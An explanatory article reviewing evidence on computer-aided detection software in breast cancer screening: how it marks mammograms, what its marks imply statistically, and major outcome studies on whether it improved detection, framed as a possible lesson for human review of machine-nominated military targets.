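# Computer-aided detection in mammography as evidence about how people check machine-nominated targets

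## How mammograms are screened and what the software's marks tell a reader

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on a medical image for a person to examine. People in many kinds of work now check what a machine has flagged, and researchers have measured the results best in breast screening, where a woman's later medical history shows whether the person and the software got her case right. It is unclear how much of this evidence applies to military target review, in which an algorithm nominates an object, place or person as a possible target and an analyst or officer accepts or rejects the nomination.

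### The screening examination

A mammogram is a set of X-ray images of the breasts. Screening programmes offer it to women without symptoms, and a standard examination has four images, two views of each breast. The person who interprets them, called the reader, is a radiologist or, in Britain, sometimes a radiographer with extra training. The reader decides whether to recall a woman for further tests or leave her until the next routine screen, not whether she has cancer.

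Fewer than 1% of these women have cancer, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008). *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (Group Health Research Institute, 2015) reports that US radiologists found cancer in about 4 of every 1,000 women. The proportion of examined cases that contain what the reader is looking for is called the base rate. The eight readers in the 2008 study each read more than 5,000 mammograms a year on average, so a reader at that pace sees a few dozen cancers a year among thousands of normal examinations. The early signs are subtle, the surrounding tissue is complicated, and readers get tired. They miss some cancers because they never look at the right spot, and others because they see the signs but dismiss them as harmless. The designers of CAD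 meant it to help with the first kind of miss.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The British programme uses double reading, so each centre needs a rule for when the two readers disagree. One of the two British centres that Gilbert and colleagues studied recalled a woman if either reader recommended it. At the other, each reader scored the case from one to five. A three or higher from either reader led to recall, a one from both meant no recall, and a two from either led to a discussion.

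A screening programme can find out which cancers it missed only by following up the women it screened. Gilbert and colleagues did this for 10,096 mammograms from the 1996 screening round. The 1996 screen had found 85 cancers. Doctors diagnosed another 49 in the three years before the next screen, 7 of them within the first year. These are called interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The 1999 screen found 96 more, and a further 85 were diagnosed after that. An interval cancer does not always mean that someone made a mistake. In studies cited by the same paper, radiologists who went back to the earlier images found some sign of abnormality in only 16% to 27% of cases.

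The usual measures of a reader's accuracy are sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. Suppose a reader examines 1,000 women, 5 of whom have cancer, and recalls 100 women, including 4 of the 5 with cancer. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, here 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall, here 899 of 995, or about 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 4%. Although the reader has decent scores on the first two measures, 96 of the 100 recalled women do not have cancer, because so few of the women examined have it.

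Sensitivity also depends on which cancers count as misses. If every interval cancer in the 1996 sample counts as a miss, the original screen had a sensitivity of 85 out of 134, or 63%. Counting none of them would give any screen a sensitivity of 100%, so that figure is uninformative.

Sensitivity and specificity have different meanings when they describe the software. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) defines the software's sensitivity as the share of cancers it marks correctly, and its specificity as the share of normal cases on which it places no marks. A single mark on any of the four images is enough for a normal case to count against specificity. The software's specificity therefore looks far worse than any reader's, but the two figures are not directly comparable.

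Automation bias is relying on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking the available evidence. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, traces the phrase to a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight by Mosier and colleagues. They divided the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is accepting a machine's output that is wrong, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless patch of tissue. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a reader passes over a visible tumour that has no mark on it. In both cases the person had the evidence needed to get it right, but having that evidence may not be enough. In experiments by Skitka and colleagues, also described in the chapter, students did simulated aviation monitoring tasks with an automated aid.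 The experimenters told them that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were completely reliable, but many students followed the aid even when the instruments contradicted it.

### From image to mark

The first commercial CAD product for mammography was the ImageChecker M1000, from the Californian company R2 Technology. *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*, an article from the international optics society SPIE, lists the system's parts as a PC-based processor, a conveyor for X-ray film, a light table and two monitors. Mammograms were still on film, so the first step was to scan them into digital form, which digital mammography later made unnecessary.

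The software then searches the image for two kinds of candidate. Masses are lumps that show up as denser areas, and microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer, particularly in clusters. For each candidate, the software measures features that its designers chose in advance, and a classifier combines the measurements into a score for how suspicious the candidate is. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* describes the older systems this way and contrasts them with later ones that learn their own features from the images. The ImageChecker, one of the older systems, had a neural network built in, so *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine* cannot be right about all of them when it calls them rule-based and says they involved no machine learning.

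The software marks every candidate that scores above a set threshold. With a lower threshold, it detects more cancers but also marks more healthy tissue, so where to set the threshold is a design choice. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, which used a later version of the ImageChecker, the thresholds were set so that the software detected about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications. At those settings, it also made an average of 1.5 false marks for masses and 1.0 for calcifications on each set of four films. A reader therefore had two or three false marks to examine and reject in a typical normal case.

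In that version, an asterisk stood for a mass, a triangle for calcifications and a four-pointed star for both together. Higher scores produced larger symbols. The symbols appeared on a reduced-resolution copy of the mammogram, and the reader went back to the mammogram itself to judge the tissue. A mark meant only that the place deserved a look, and the reader still had to classify whatever was there.

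Alberdi and colleagues distinguish two ways the software can miss a cancer. It may leave all four images unmarked, or it may mark other places but not the cancer. The second case looks to the reader like any other marked mammogram.

Readers are meant to interpret the images before they see the marks. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) describes a system that brings regions to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading. In the typical procedure described in Alberdi and colleagues' handbook chapter, the reader interprets the mammogram as usual, switches on the marks, checks for anything overlooked and revises the first assessment if necessary. A reader who keeps to this order and never withdraws a finding because it lacks a mark can only gain detections from CAD.

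Studies and clinics differ in how strictly they make readers examine the mammogram before seeing the marks. Gilbert and colleagues had their readers write down any abnormalities before opening the marks. In an earlier British trial, whose method Alberdi and colleagues used in their own experiments, readers had the films on a viewer and the marks on a paper printout, and were told to look at the films first. Training also differed. Gilbert and colleagues' readers spent two months on practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, to get them used to rejecting marks when cancer is rare.

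### Approval, payment and spread in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker on 26 June 1998. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported studies in which the device raised radiologists' detection from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. These early studies established a potential benefit before there was any large record of ordinary practice. The FDA approved a second product, Second Look from CADx Medical Systems, on 31 January 2002, according to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002).

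Few clinics used CAD until Medicare, the public insurance scheme that covers mainly Americans over 65, began paying for it. The Group Health Research Institute dates both the payment and the wide use to 2002. According to a 2016 rule in the Federal Register, a law from 2000 had already required Medicare to pay extra when a clinic used CAD, but only for mammograms between April and December 2001, and the agency in charge kept its payment rates after the requirement expired.

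The software then spread fast. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that CAD was used with 5% of digital screening mammograms in 2003 and 83% in 2012. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (Rao, Levin and colleagues, 2010) found that it was used with three-quarters of all screening mammograms in 2008. At Medicare's rate of $7 an examination, CAD cost an estimated $400 million a year nationally, and many private insurers paid about three times that rate. The Group Health Research Institute pointed this out when it publicised one of the large outcome studies that found no gain in accuracy.

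Separate payment for CAD ended with the 2017 fee schedule. The rule in the Federal Register replaced the old billing codes with new ones that cover the mammogram and CAD together. The agency set the value of the physician's work in the new codes at the old value for the mammogram plus the old value for CAD, so the total payment for mammography stayed roughly the same. One commenter protested that a 2000 law required separate payment, and the agency replied that the requirement had applied only to 2001. In February 2020, the FDA moved CAD devices out of the class that requires premarket approval.

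### How much a mark says about a case

Suppose 1,000 women come for screening and 5 of them have cancer. The software marks 90% of the cancers and leaves 27% of the normal cases without marks. For simplicity, suppose also that when it misses a cancer, it leaves no marks anywhere on that woman's mammograms. The numbers of women are averages over many such groups, so some are fractions.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total | Chance of cancer |
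|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 4.5 | 726.4 | 730.9 | about 1 in 160 |
| Unmarked | 0.5 | 268.6 | 269.1 | about 1 in 540 |
| All women | 5 | 995 | 1,000 | 1 in 200 |

Before the software runs, the chance that a given woman has cancer is 1 in 200. If a mark appears, the chance rises only slightly, to about 1 in 160 (a positive predictive value of 0.6%). If no mark appears, it drops to about 1 in 540.

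Likelihood ratios express the same result without the base rate. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how often it occurs in women with cancer divided by how often it occurs in women without, and multiplying the odds of cancer by this ratio gives the new odds:

- for a mark, 0.90 / 0.73 ≈ 1.2
- for no mark, 0.10 / 0.27 ≈ 0.37

A mark multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.2, while having no marks divides them by 2.7, so having no marks is the stronger evidence. The software marks nearly three-quarters of normal cases, so a case with no marks is fairly unusual, and it is rarer still when there is a cancer. Having no marks has the larger effect whenever specificity × (1 − specificity) is greater than sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity). With sensitivity at 90%, this is true for any specificity between 10% and 90%.

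Neither the 90% nor the 27% is a figure for routine screening. The 90% comes from an early evaluation of the ImageChecker, and the 27% comes from a test set that Alberdi and colleagues assembled for an experiment, which included only 30 normal cases. The measure behind the 27% ranged from 23% to 41% across the three sets in the earlier British trial. The ratios become 1.2 for a mark and 0.43 for no mark at 23%, and 1.5 and 0.24 at 41%, so the conclusion holds across that range.

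The result depends more on the 90% figure for sensitivity. The British trial had 60 cancers, including 20 interval cancers that a panel of radiologists had classed as missed at screening. The software failed to mark about 16 of the 60, which gives a sensitivity of roughly 73%. With a specificity of 27%, both likelihood ratios equal 1, so neither the presence nor the absence of a mark would change the probability that a woman has cancer.

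But that calculation still assumes that the software leaves no marks on the images of any cancer it misses, which is too strict when false marks are so common. If false marks appear on those images as often as on normal ones, the specificity cancels out of the ratio for the absence of marks, which then equals the share of cancers the software misses. That share is 0.10 in the early evaluation and 0.27 in the British trial, while the ratio for a mark stays near 1.3 in both. Under this more realistic assumption, the absence of marks is again the stronger evidence, and its strength depends entirely on the share of cancers the software misses.

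The data from Gilbert and colleagues allow a rough check on a larger sample. The software left 36% of 861 normal cases unmarked and marked the cancer in 80 of the 85 cases that the 1996 screen had found. Under the table's simple assumption, these figures give likelihood ratios of about 1.5 for a marked case and 0.17 for an unmarked one. With 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a marked case would have a 1 in 137 chance of cancer and an unmarked case about 1 in 1,200.

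This check makes the software look better than it is, because human readers had already found those 85 cancers without its help. In the same study, 65% of all the women in the sample who had cancer at the 1996 screen or developed it later had a mark somewhere on their 1996 images, against 64% of the normal cases. Many of the later cancers were presumably not visible in 1996, so this comparison isn't a fair measure of the software either. But it does show how much the value of a mark depends on which cancers are counted.

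When a reader follows the intended order, the cancers that matter are those the reader missed on the first look. In the invented example, the reader recalled 100 women and left 900, one of whom had cancer, so each remaining woman's chance of cancer was 1 in 900 before any marks appeared. The software may well have less than a 90% chance of marking that cancer, since what hides a tumour from a person can also hide it from an algorithm. Alberdi and colleagues argue in their handbook chapter that how often the reader and software fail on the same case matters more than their average error rates. In the sample of Gilbert and colleagues, the software correctly marked 16 of the 49 interval cancers, a third, compared with 94% of the cancers caught at screening. Even allowing for interval cancers that nobody could have seen, the absence of a mark is most informative about cancers that a reader would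 have found anyway.

A mark also shows the reader where to look, which a ratio for the whole case doesn't capture. A reader who looks there and finds a faint mass has benefited, even if the presence of a mark barely changed the odds of cancer. CAD is supposed to work this way, but it depends on the reader giving each mark serious attention when nearly all of them are false. Alberdi and colleagues quote an average of 2.06 marks per case from the early evaluation. At that rate, the software would make about 2,060 marks for 1,000 women. If it marked each of the 4.5 detected cancers on both views, about 9 of those marks would be correct, or 1 in 230.

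Radiologists estimate these chances poorly when they have only the numbers. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 28 radiologists estimated the chance of cancer from a base rate, the true-positive and false-positive rates of an imaginary CAD system, and its result for a mammogram they could not see. One condition was close to the worked example, with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 75%. The correct answers there were 1 in 158 after a positive result and about 1 in 1,000 after a negative one. Across all conditions, their answers were too high by 30 percentage points on average, and the base rate had no statistically significant effect on them. The radiologists overestimated after negative results too, even when the system detected every cancer and the chance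 was therefore zero. In the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which used real mammograms, readers with CAD recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers than readers without it, although such overestimates ought to make readers too wary of unmarked cases.

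## Whether screening with the software found more cancers

CAD makes screening more sensitive only if readers find more cancers through its marks than they miss by relying on them. Experiments with selected mammograms, like the one by Alberdi and colleagues, cannot measure this because readers see far more cancers in them than in ordinary work. It can be measured by counting the cancers found in routine screening, but this takes hundreds of thousands of mammograms because only 4 or 5 women in every 1,000 have a detectable cancer. Between 2001 and 2015, several teams did this for the older systems, with results ranging from no increase in cancers found to an increase of a fifth.

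### Two decisions on each mammogram

Freer and Ulissey (2001) reported one of the most favourable results, after screening 12,860 women over a year at a community breast centre in Plano, Texas. A radiologist read each mammogram without CAD, then looked at the software's marks and decided again. Radiologists found 41 cancers before seeing the marks and 49 after, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, and the share of cancers found at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%. According to CancerNetwork, Freer told a meeting of radiologists that no other new technology had raised his clinic's detection rate by 20% at one time.

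Because the same radiologist read the same images both times, differences between patients or clinics cannot explain the eight extra cancers. The extra recalls also led to a cancer diagnosis about as often as the ordinary ones. The recall rate rose by 1.2 percentage points, or about 154 women, which is 19 recalls for each extra cancer, compared with about 20 per cancer in the unaided readings. The radiologists achieved this by rejecting 97.4% of the software's marks, according to a later review, *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

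Eight is a small number, though, and a repeat of the study could easily have found four extra cancers or fourteen. Reading in this order also limits the harm CAD can do. The first reading may not show how well a radiologist works alone, because someone who knows that the marks are coming may search less thoroughly. The study would then credit CAD with cancers that the same person would otherwise have found.

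### Ordinary practice in 2007

In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of everyday screening that had very different results. They collected 429,345 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado, and used cancer registries to identify the women diagnosed within a year. Seven of the facilities adopted the ImageChecker during those years, and their radiologists read 31,186 mammograms with it.

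At those seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% before adoption to 87.2% after it. The recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, or 31 more women in every 1,000, and biopsies rose by 19.7%. The radiologists found almost the same number of cancers, 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before adoption and 4.20 after. Fenton and colleagues calculated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer, compared with 19 extra recalls per additional cancer in Texas.

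Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0% after adoption, but the study could not show whether CAD was responsible. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, was 76.3% to 84.0% before adoption and 77.3% to 89.4% afterwards. Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. The team estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to have a good chance of detecting an effect on sensitivity.

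Recalls and sensitivity may both rise only because readers have become quicker to recall women. To measure accuracy separately, Fenton and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of cancers recalled against the share of healthy women recalled as a reader becomes more or less willing to recall. A reader who simply recalls more women moves along the curve, and the area under it stays the same. The area equals the chance that a reader rates a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. After adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, the area was significantly lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919; P = 0.005). Fenton and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for the two areas.

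MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reported that the radiologist Ferris Hall, in an editorial published with the study, called it the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening so far and described its results as surprising and disappointing. Other radiologists criticised the study's method. According to Yee (2008), *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, they objected that only seven facilities had used CAD, that different radiologists had read mammograms with and without it, and that readers need time to get used to it.

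The small number of adopting facilities is a fair objection to the sensitivity result, but the fall in specificity was measured on 31,030 mammograms of women without cancer, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 38 radiologists at the adopting facilities had read an average of only 821 mammograms each with CAD, so they may still have been learning to use it. When Fenton and colleagues excluded each facility's first three months of use, the loss of specificity became slightly larger, but three months may be too short for people who used the software so little.

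The 36 facilities that never adopted CAD also had older patients with denser breasts, which make cancers harder to see. This affects comparisons between the two groups of facilities much more than the before-and-after comparison at the seven that adopted CAD, because their patients changed little when it arrived. The before-and-after comparison does, however, include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Specificity at the seven facilities fell to 87.2%, well below the 89.2% at the facilities without CAD. The seven had started with higher specificity than the others, so some drift back towards the average would be unsurprising, but that would not take them below it.

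### One reader with CAD against two readers

In *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms* (2008), Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, North Carolina, reviewed 231,221 examinations from his practice between 2001 and 2005. The practice had two radiologists read every screening mammogram until 2003, when it switched to one radiologist with CAD. The same nine radiologists worked under both arrangements and read an average of 13,201 mammograms each with the software, so the study could answer the complaint about inexperience.

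One reader with CAD had a sensitivity of 90.4%, against 88.0% for two readers, a difference that could be due to chance. The recall rate was significantly lower with CAD, at 10.6% against 11.9%. Gromet also compared CAD with the first of the two readers, whose decisions the practice had recorded separately. That reader had a sensitivity of 81.4% and recalled 10.2% of the women, so CAD seemed to add nine percentage points of sensitivity with very few extra recalls.

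The number of cancers found supports a more modest conclusion. It rose only from 4.12 per 1,000 for the first reader alone to 4.20 with CAD, compared with 4.46 for two readers. Dividing each detection rate by its sensitivity gives the rate of all cancers the practice knew about, which was roughly 5.1 per 1,000 in the years of double reading and 4.6 in the CAD years. If the later group of women really had fewer cancers, readers with CAD found a larger share of them, as Gromet concluded. If the practice instead heard about fewer of the cancers it had missed, measured sensitivity would rise without any help from CAD. The rates alone cannot show which explanation is right. The first reader also knew that a colleague would check the same films, and may have been less careful than a radiologist working alone.

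*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the results of CADET II, an English trial that avoided the problem of comparing different women in different years. The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to have their films read by two readers, by one reader with CAD, or both ways, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly all the women therefore had both readings, so they served as their own comparison. The readers were radiologists, breast clinicians and trained technologists, according to NEJM Clinician, and a third reader or a pair of readers settled disagreements in the double readings.

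Two readers found 199 of the 227 cancers detected in the trial (87.7%), and one reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). Two readers recalled 3.4% of women and one reader with CAD recalled 3.9%, a small but statistically significant difference of 5 women per 1,000. The cancer totals were nearly equal, but the two arrangements often differed on which cancers they found. Two readers missed 28 and one reader with CAD missed 29, and a follow-up study described in Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology* confirmed that each arrangement caught cancers that the other had missed.

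CADET II had no group with a single reader and no CAD, which was how most American clinics had worked before they bought the software. The benefit of adding CAD to a single reader can still be estimated indirectly. According to Cardiovascular Business, adding a second reader finds 4% to 13% more cancers. If CAD is as good as a second reader, it should add about as much to a reader working alone. The trial's investigators drew the same conclusion in a passage quoted by Yee (2008) in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*, writing that CAD could raise detection to the level of double reading where single reading is standard. Larger American studies were needed to test whether it did so in clinics there.

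### Larger American studies

In *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) studied the question again with far more data. They used records of more than 1.6 million film mammograms taken between 1998 and 2006 from 684,956 women at 90 facilities in seven states. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months within the study period. The sample probably includes many mammograms from the 2007 study, since both came from the same federally funded research consortium and the years overlap, so the two results are not independent.

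CAD was again associated with more false alarms. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.87 for specificity, meaning that the odds of a correct negative result for a healthy woman were 13% lower with CAD. This loss was much smaller than in 2007, when the ratio was 0.68. The ratio for sensitivity was 1.06, which was not statistically significant. The cancers found with CAD were no smaller or less advanced than those found without it, although screening is meant to find cancers earlier.

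The unadjusted fall in cancer detection after facilities adopted CAD is poor evidence that CAD did harm. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports that radiologists at these facilities found 3.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adoption and 3.2 after it, a drop of one ninth. After adjustment for factors including the women's characteristics and the year of the mammogram, the odds ratio for finding a cancer was 1.01, or almost no difference.

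All these studies used film, and Fenton and colleagues acknowledged that scanning it might add noise and make CAD perform worse. This could not explain the favourable results from CADET II and Gromet's practice, which also used film, but CAD might still have worked better on digital images.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 digital mammography examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with and 91.4% without. The recall rate was 8.7% with CAD and 9.1% without, whereas the film studies by Fenton's teams had found an increase in recalls with CAD.

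Lehman and colleagues also dealt with the learning objection more thoroughly, by leaving out each radiologist's entire first year with CAD. None of the results changed. But they could not assign women to CAD at random, and the two groups differed. For example, Asian and Pacific Islander women accounted for 34% of the examinations without CAD and 7% of those with it. The analysis adjusted for ethnicity, age and time since the last mammogram, but clinics might have used CAD more often for difficult cases in ways the records did not capture.

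### The same radiologists with and without CAD

If less skilled radiologists tend to work at clinics with CAD, the software will look worse than it is. Researchers can adjust for this only as far as they can measure skill, and Lehman and colleagues had no data on the radiologists' experience. But 107 of their radiologists read mammograms both with and without CAD during the study. Comparing each radiologist's readings with CAD to the same radiologist's readings without it removes the effect of any differences in skill that stay constant.

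In this comparison, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. The odds ratio was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.97. For a radiologist who finds 89.6% of cancers without CAD, the odds of finding a given cancer are 0.896 / 0.104, or 8.6 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.53 gives 4.6 to 1, which is a sensitivity of 82%. The same calculation gives 71% at the lower end of the interval and 89.3% at the upper end. The true effect could therefore be a loss of anywhere from 0.3 percentage points, which a clinic would not notice, to 18 percentage points.

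The interval is wide because the radiologists saw few cancers without CAD. They read 45,990 examinations without it, which would include about 225 cancers at a rate of about 5 per 1,000, or two for each radiologist. The median radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of examinations. These radiologists worked at some sites with CAD and at others without, so the patients and working conditions could differ even when the reader was the same. Lehman and colleagues warned that this was a subgroup analysis and needed caution. The result is a serious sign that CAD can make readers miss cancers, but it is weak evidence about how many they miss.

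### Why the results differ

The studies compared CAD with different things, as the table shows. The figures are unadjusted except for those from Lehman and colleagues, which come from their statistical model. The detection rates for CADET II are calculated assuming 28,204 women, the number available for analysis according to NEJM Clinician.

| Study | Comparison without CAD | Cancers found per 1,000, without CAD | Cancers found per 1,000, with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD |
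|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | Same reader, before seeing the marks | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2007 | Same facilities, before adoption | 4.15 | 4.20 | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Gromet | First of two readers | 4.12 | 4.20 | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Gromet | Two readers | 4.46 | 4.20 | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| CADET II | Two readers | 7.1 | 7.0 | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2011 | Same facilities, before adoption | 3.6 | 3.2 | about 8%, false alarms only | about 9%, false alarms only |
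| Lehman and colleagues | Other examinations, one reader in most cases | 4.1 | 4.1 | 9.1% | 8.7% |

The finding that one reader with CAD did as well as two readers is useful to a programme that already pays for two, because CAD could save one reader's time. It is less informative for a clinic with one reader, which would buy CAD to find additional cancers. CADET II and the American outcome studies could both be right if English readers gained something from CAD that American readers did not.

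Readers' experience plausibly affects whether CAD helps, because a reader has to reject thousands of false marks and still recognise the rare one that points to a missed cancer. The English readers recalled fewer than half as many women as American radiologists did, and found more cancers per 1,000. Gromet's nine radiologists each read an average of 9,531 mammograms a year, while at the facilities that adopted CAD in the 2007 study, about half of the mammograms read with it went to radiologists who read no more than 2,000 a year. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD with single reader works for breast screening, Spanish say* (2014) reports that a Spanish institution replaced two readers with one reader and CAD, and that its own study supported the change only for experienced radiologists. However, none of these studies separated the effect of experience from other differences between the clinics.

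Radiologists may also follow a stricter procedure in a study than in a busy clinic. The radiologists in Texas had to read each mammogram unaided before they saw the marks. In everyday work, nobody checks whether a radiologist does a full search first or drops a suspicion because the software left the area unmarked. Fenton suggested to Yee in 2011 that doctors might not be using CAD effectively in daily practice. This explanation fits the results, but the large American studies could not test it because they had no record of how radiologists read each mammogram.

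### How large a gain the data leave open

"No improvement" in these studies means that researchers could measure no average gain in ordinary American practice. CAD may still have helped some readers find cancers, and the data do not rule out a small average benefit. Lehman and colleagues' adjusted odds ratio for finding a cancer was 0.99, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.15. Applied to a rate of 4.1 cancers per 1,000, that interval runs from 0.7 fewer to 0.6 more cancers found per 1,000. It excludes a gain of a fifth, as in Texas, but includes the whole 4% to 13% gain expected from a second reader.

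Their sensitivity estimate allows for less benefit. The odds ratio was 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.10. Sensitivity was 87.3% without CAD, so this interval puts sensitivity with CAD between about 80% and 88%, at most about one percentage point higher. These intervals account only for chance, and an unmeasured difference between the two groups of women could shift them in either direction. Still, a benefit large enough to justify the $400 million a year that CAD cost would be hard to reconcile with them. An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies, which Lehman and colleagues cite, had also found a significant increase in recalls but not in cancers detected.

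The evidence of harm is less consistent than the lack of benefit:

- Specificity fell in both of the film studies by Fenton's teams, but not in the digital study by Lehman and colleagues.
- The ROC area was lower with CAD in the 2007 study, and a similar measure was lower in 2015 (0.84 against 0.88).
- Sensitivity was significantly lower only among the 107 radiologists who read both ways.

CAD may also have changed which cancers radiologists found. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some cases would never become dangerous. In the 2015 study, radiologists found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.9 without, a statistically significant difference. The rates of invasive cancer were similar, at 2.9 with CAD and 3.0 without. The two earlier studies by Fenton's teams found differences in the same direction,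 but they were not statistically significant. A likely reason is that DCIS often appears as microcalcifications, which the software is best at marking. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, cites a sensitivity of 98% to 99% for cancers that appear as calcifications, but 75% to 89% for other signs and as little as 50% in some cases. Only 15% to 20% of the cancers found at screening appear as calcifications, and some of the extra DCIS cases the software helped to find may not have needed treatment.

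By 2015, Fenton was calling on Congress to end Medicare's coverage of CAD, in a commentary on the work of Lehman and colleagues that was adapted as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. An average gain near zero is enough for a buyer to decide against CAD. It is less informative about the readers, because CAD could produce the same average by having no effect on them or by helping with some cancers and hurting with others. The large American studies could not distinguish these possibilities because they recorded whether radiologists had CAD, but not which cancers it had marked.

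## What readers do with cancers the software did not mark

A British trial recorded what the software marked on each mammogram and what readers decided with and without the marks. Alberdi and colleagues later borrowed its method, and its records let other researchers examine the cancers the software had missed.

### A trial with no average effect

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, asked whether less qualified readers with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader. They studied 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians from the British screening programme. Each reader judged 180 mammograms twice, once with marks from the ImageChecker and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. Sixty of the women had cancer, and the software correctly marked 45 of these cancers.

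Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between reading with and without CAD. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports that readers missed 24.7% of the cancers without CAD and 24.2% with it. They recalled 18.3% of the healthy women without CAD and 18.2% with it.

CAD could have reduced misses much more than it did. Without it, the readers missed cancers 741 times, and 314 of those misses were on cancers that the software had marked correctly. If they had acted on every correct mark and missed no more of the other cancers, the miss rate would have fallen to 14.3%. When they could see the marks, they still missed correctly marked cancers 279 times.

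Alberdi and colleagues tested whether readers ignored the marks by looking at decisions that changed between the two readings. In 2,988 pairs of readings of the same cancer by the same person, 220 decisions were better with CAD and 202 were worse. People often change their minds when they read a difficult image twice, but if the marks had no influence, the changes should go both ways equally often, whether or not the software had marked the cancer. But when the software had marked the cancer, 147 decisions improved and 113 got worse. When it had missed the cancer, 73 improved and 89 got worse.

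The difference between these two patterns was statistically significant (P = 0.027), but the test treated every pair of readings as independent. The same 50 people and 60 cancers recur throughout, so the evidence is weaker than the P value suggests. The harm was also small and could easily be due to chance. Without CAD, readers missed 57.1% of the 15 cancers the software did not mark, compared with 59.4% with it.

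### Sixty cases chosen for the software's misses

Fifteen cancers were too few for a good estimate of how readers behave when the software fails, and only three to six of them had no marks. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's archive for their 2004 experiment. Thirty had cancer. The software had marked the cancer in 10 of these, marked only other places in 11, and marked nothing in 9.

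Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial judged the new set with CAD and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but the result was so low that they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same mammograms without CAD, to check whether the cases were unusually hard. This group recalled 68% of the cancers.

The table gives the share of correct decisions, meaning recall for a woman with cancer and no recall for a healthy one. The last column, calculated from these percentages, compares how readily the two groups of readers recalled women.

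| Cases | Number | Correct with CAD | Correct without CAD | Odds of recall without CAD ÷ odds with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | 2.1 |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 11 | 53% | 66% | 1.7 |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% | 3.2 |
| No cancer, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% | 1.7 |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% | 2.1 |

(Alberdi and colleagues put the software's specificity on this set at 27%, but 18 unmarked cases out of 30 is 60% by their own definition.)

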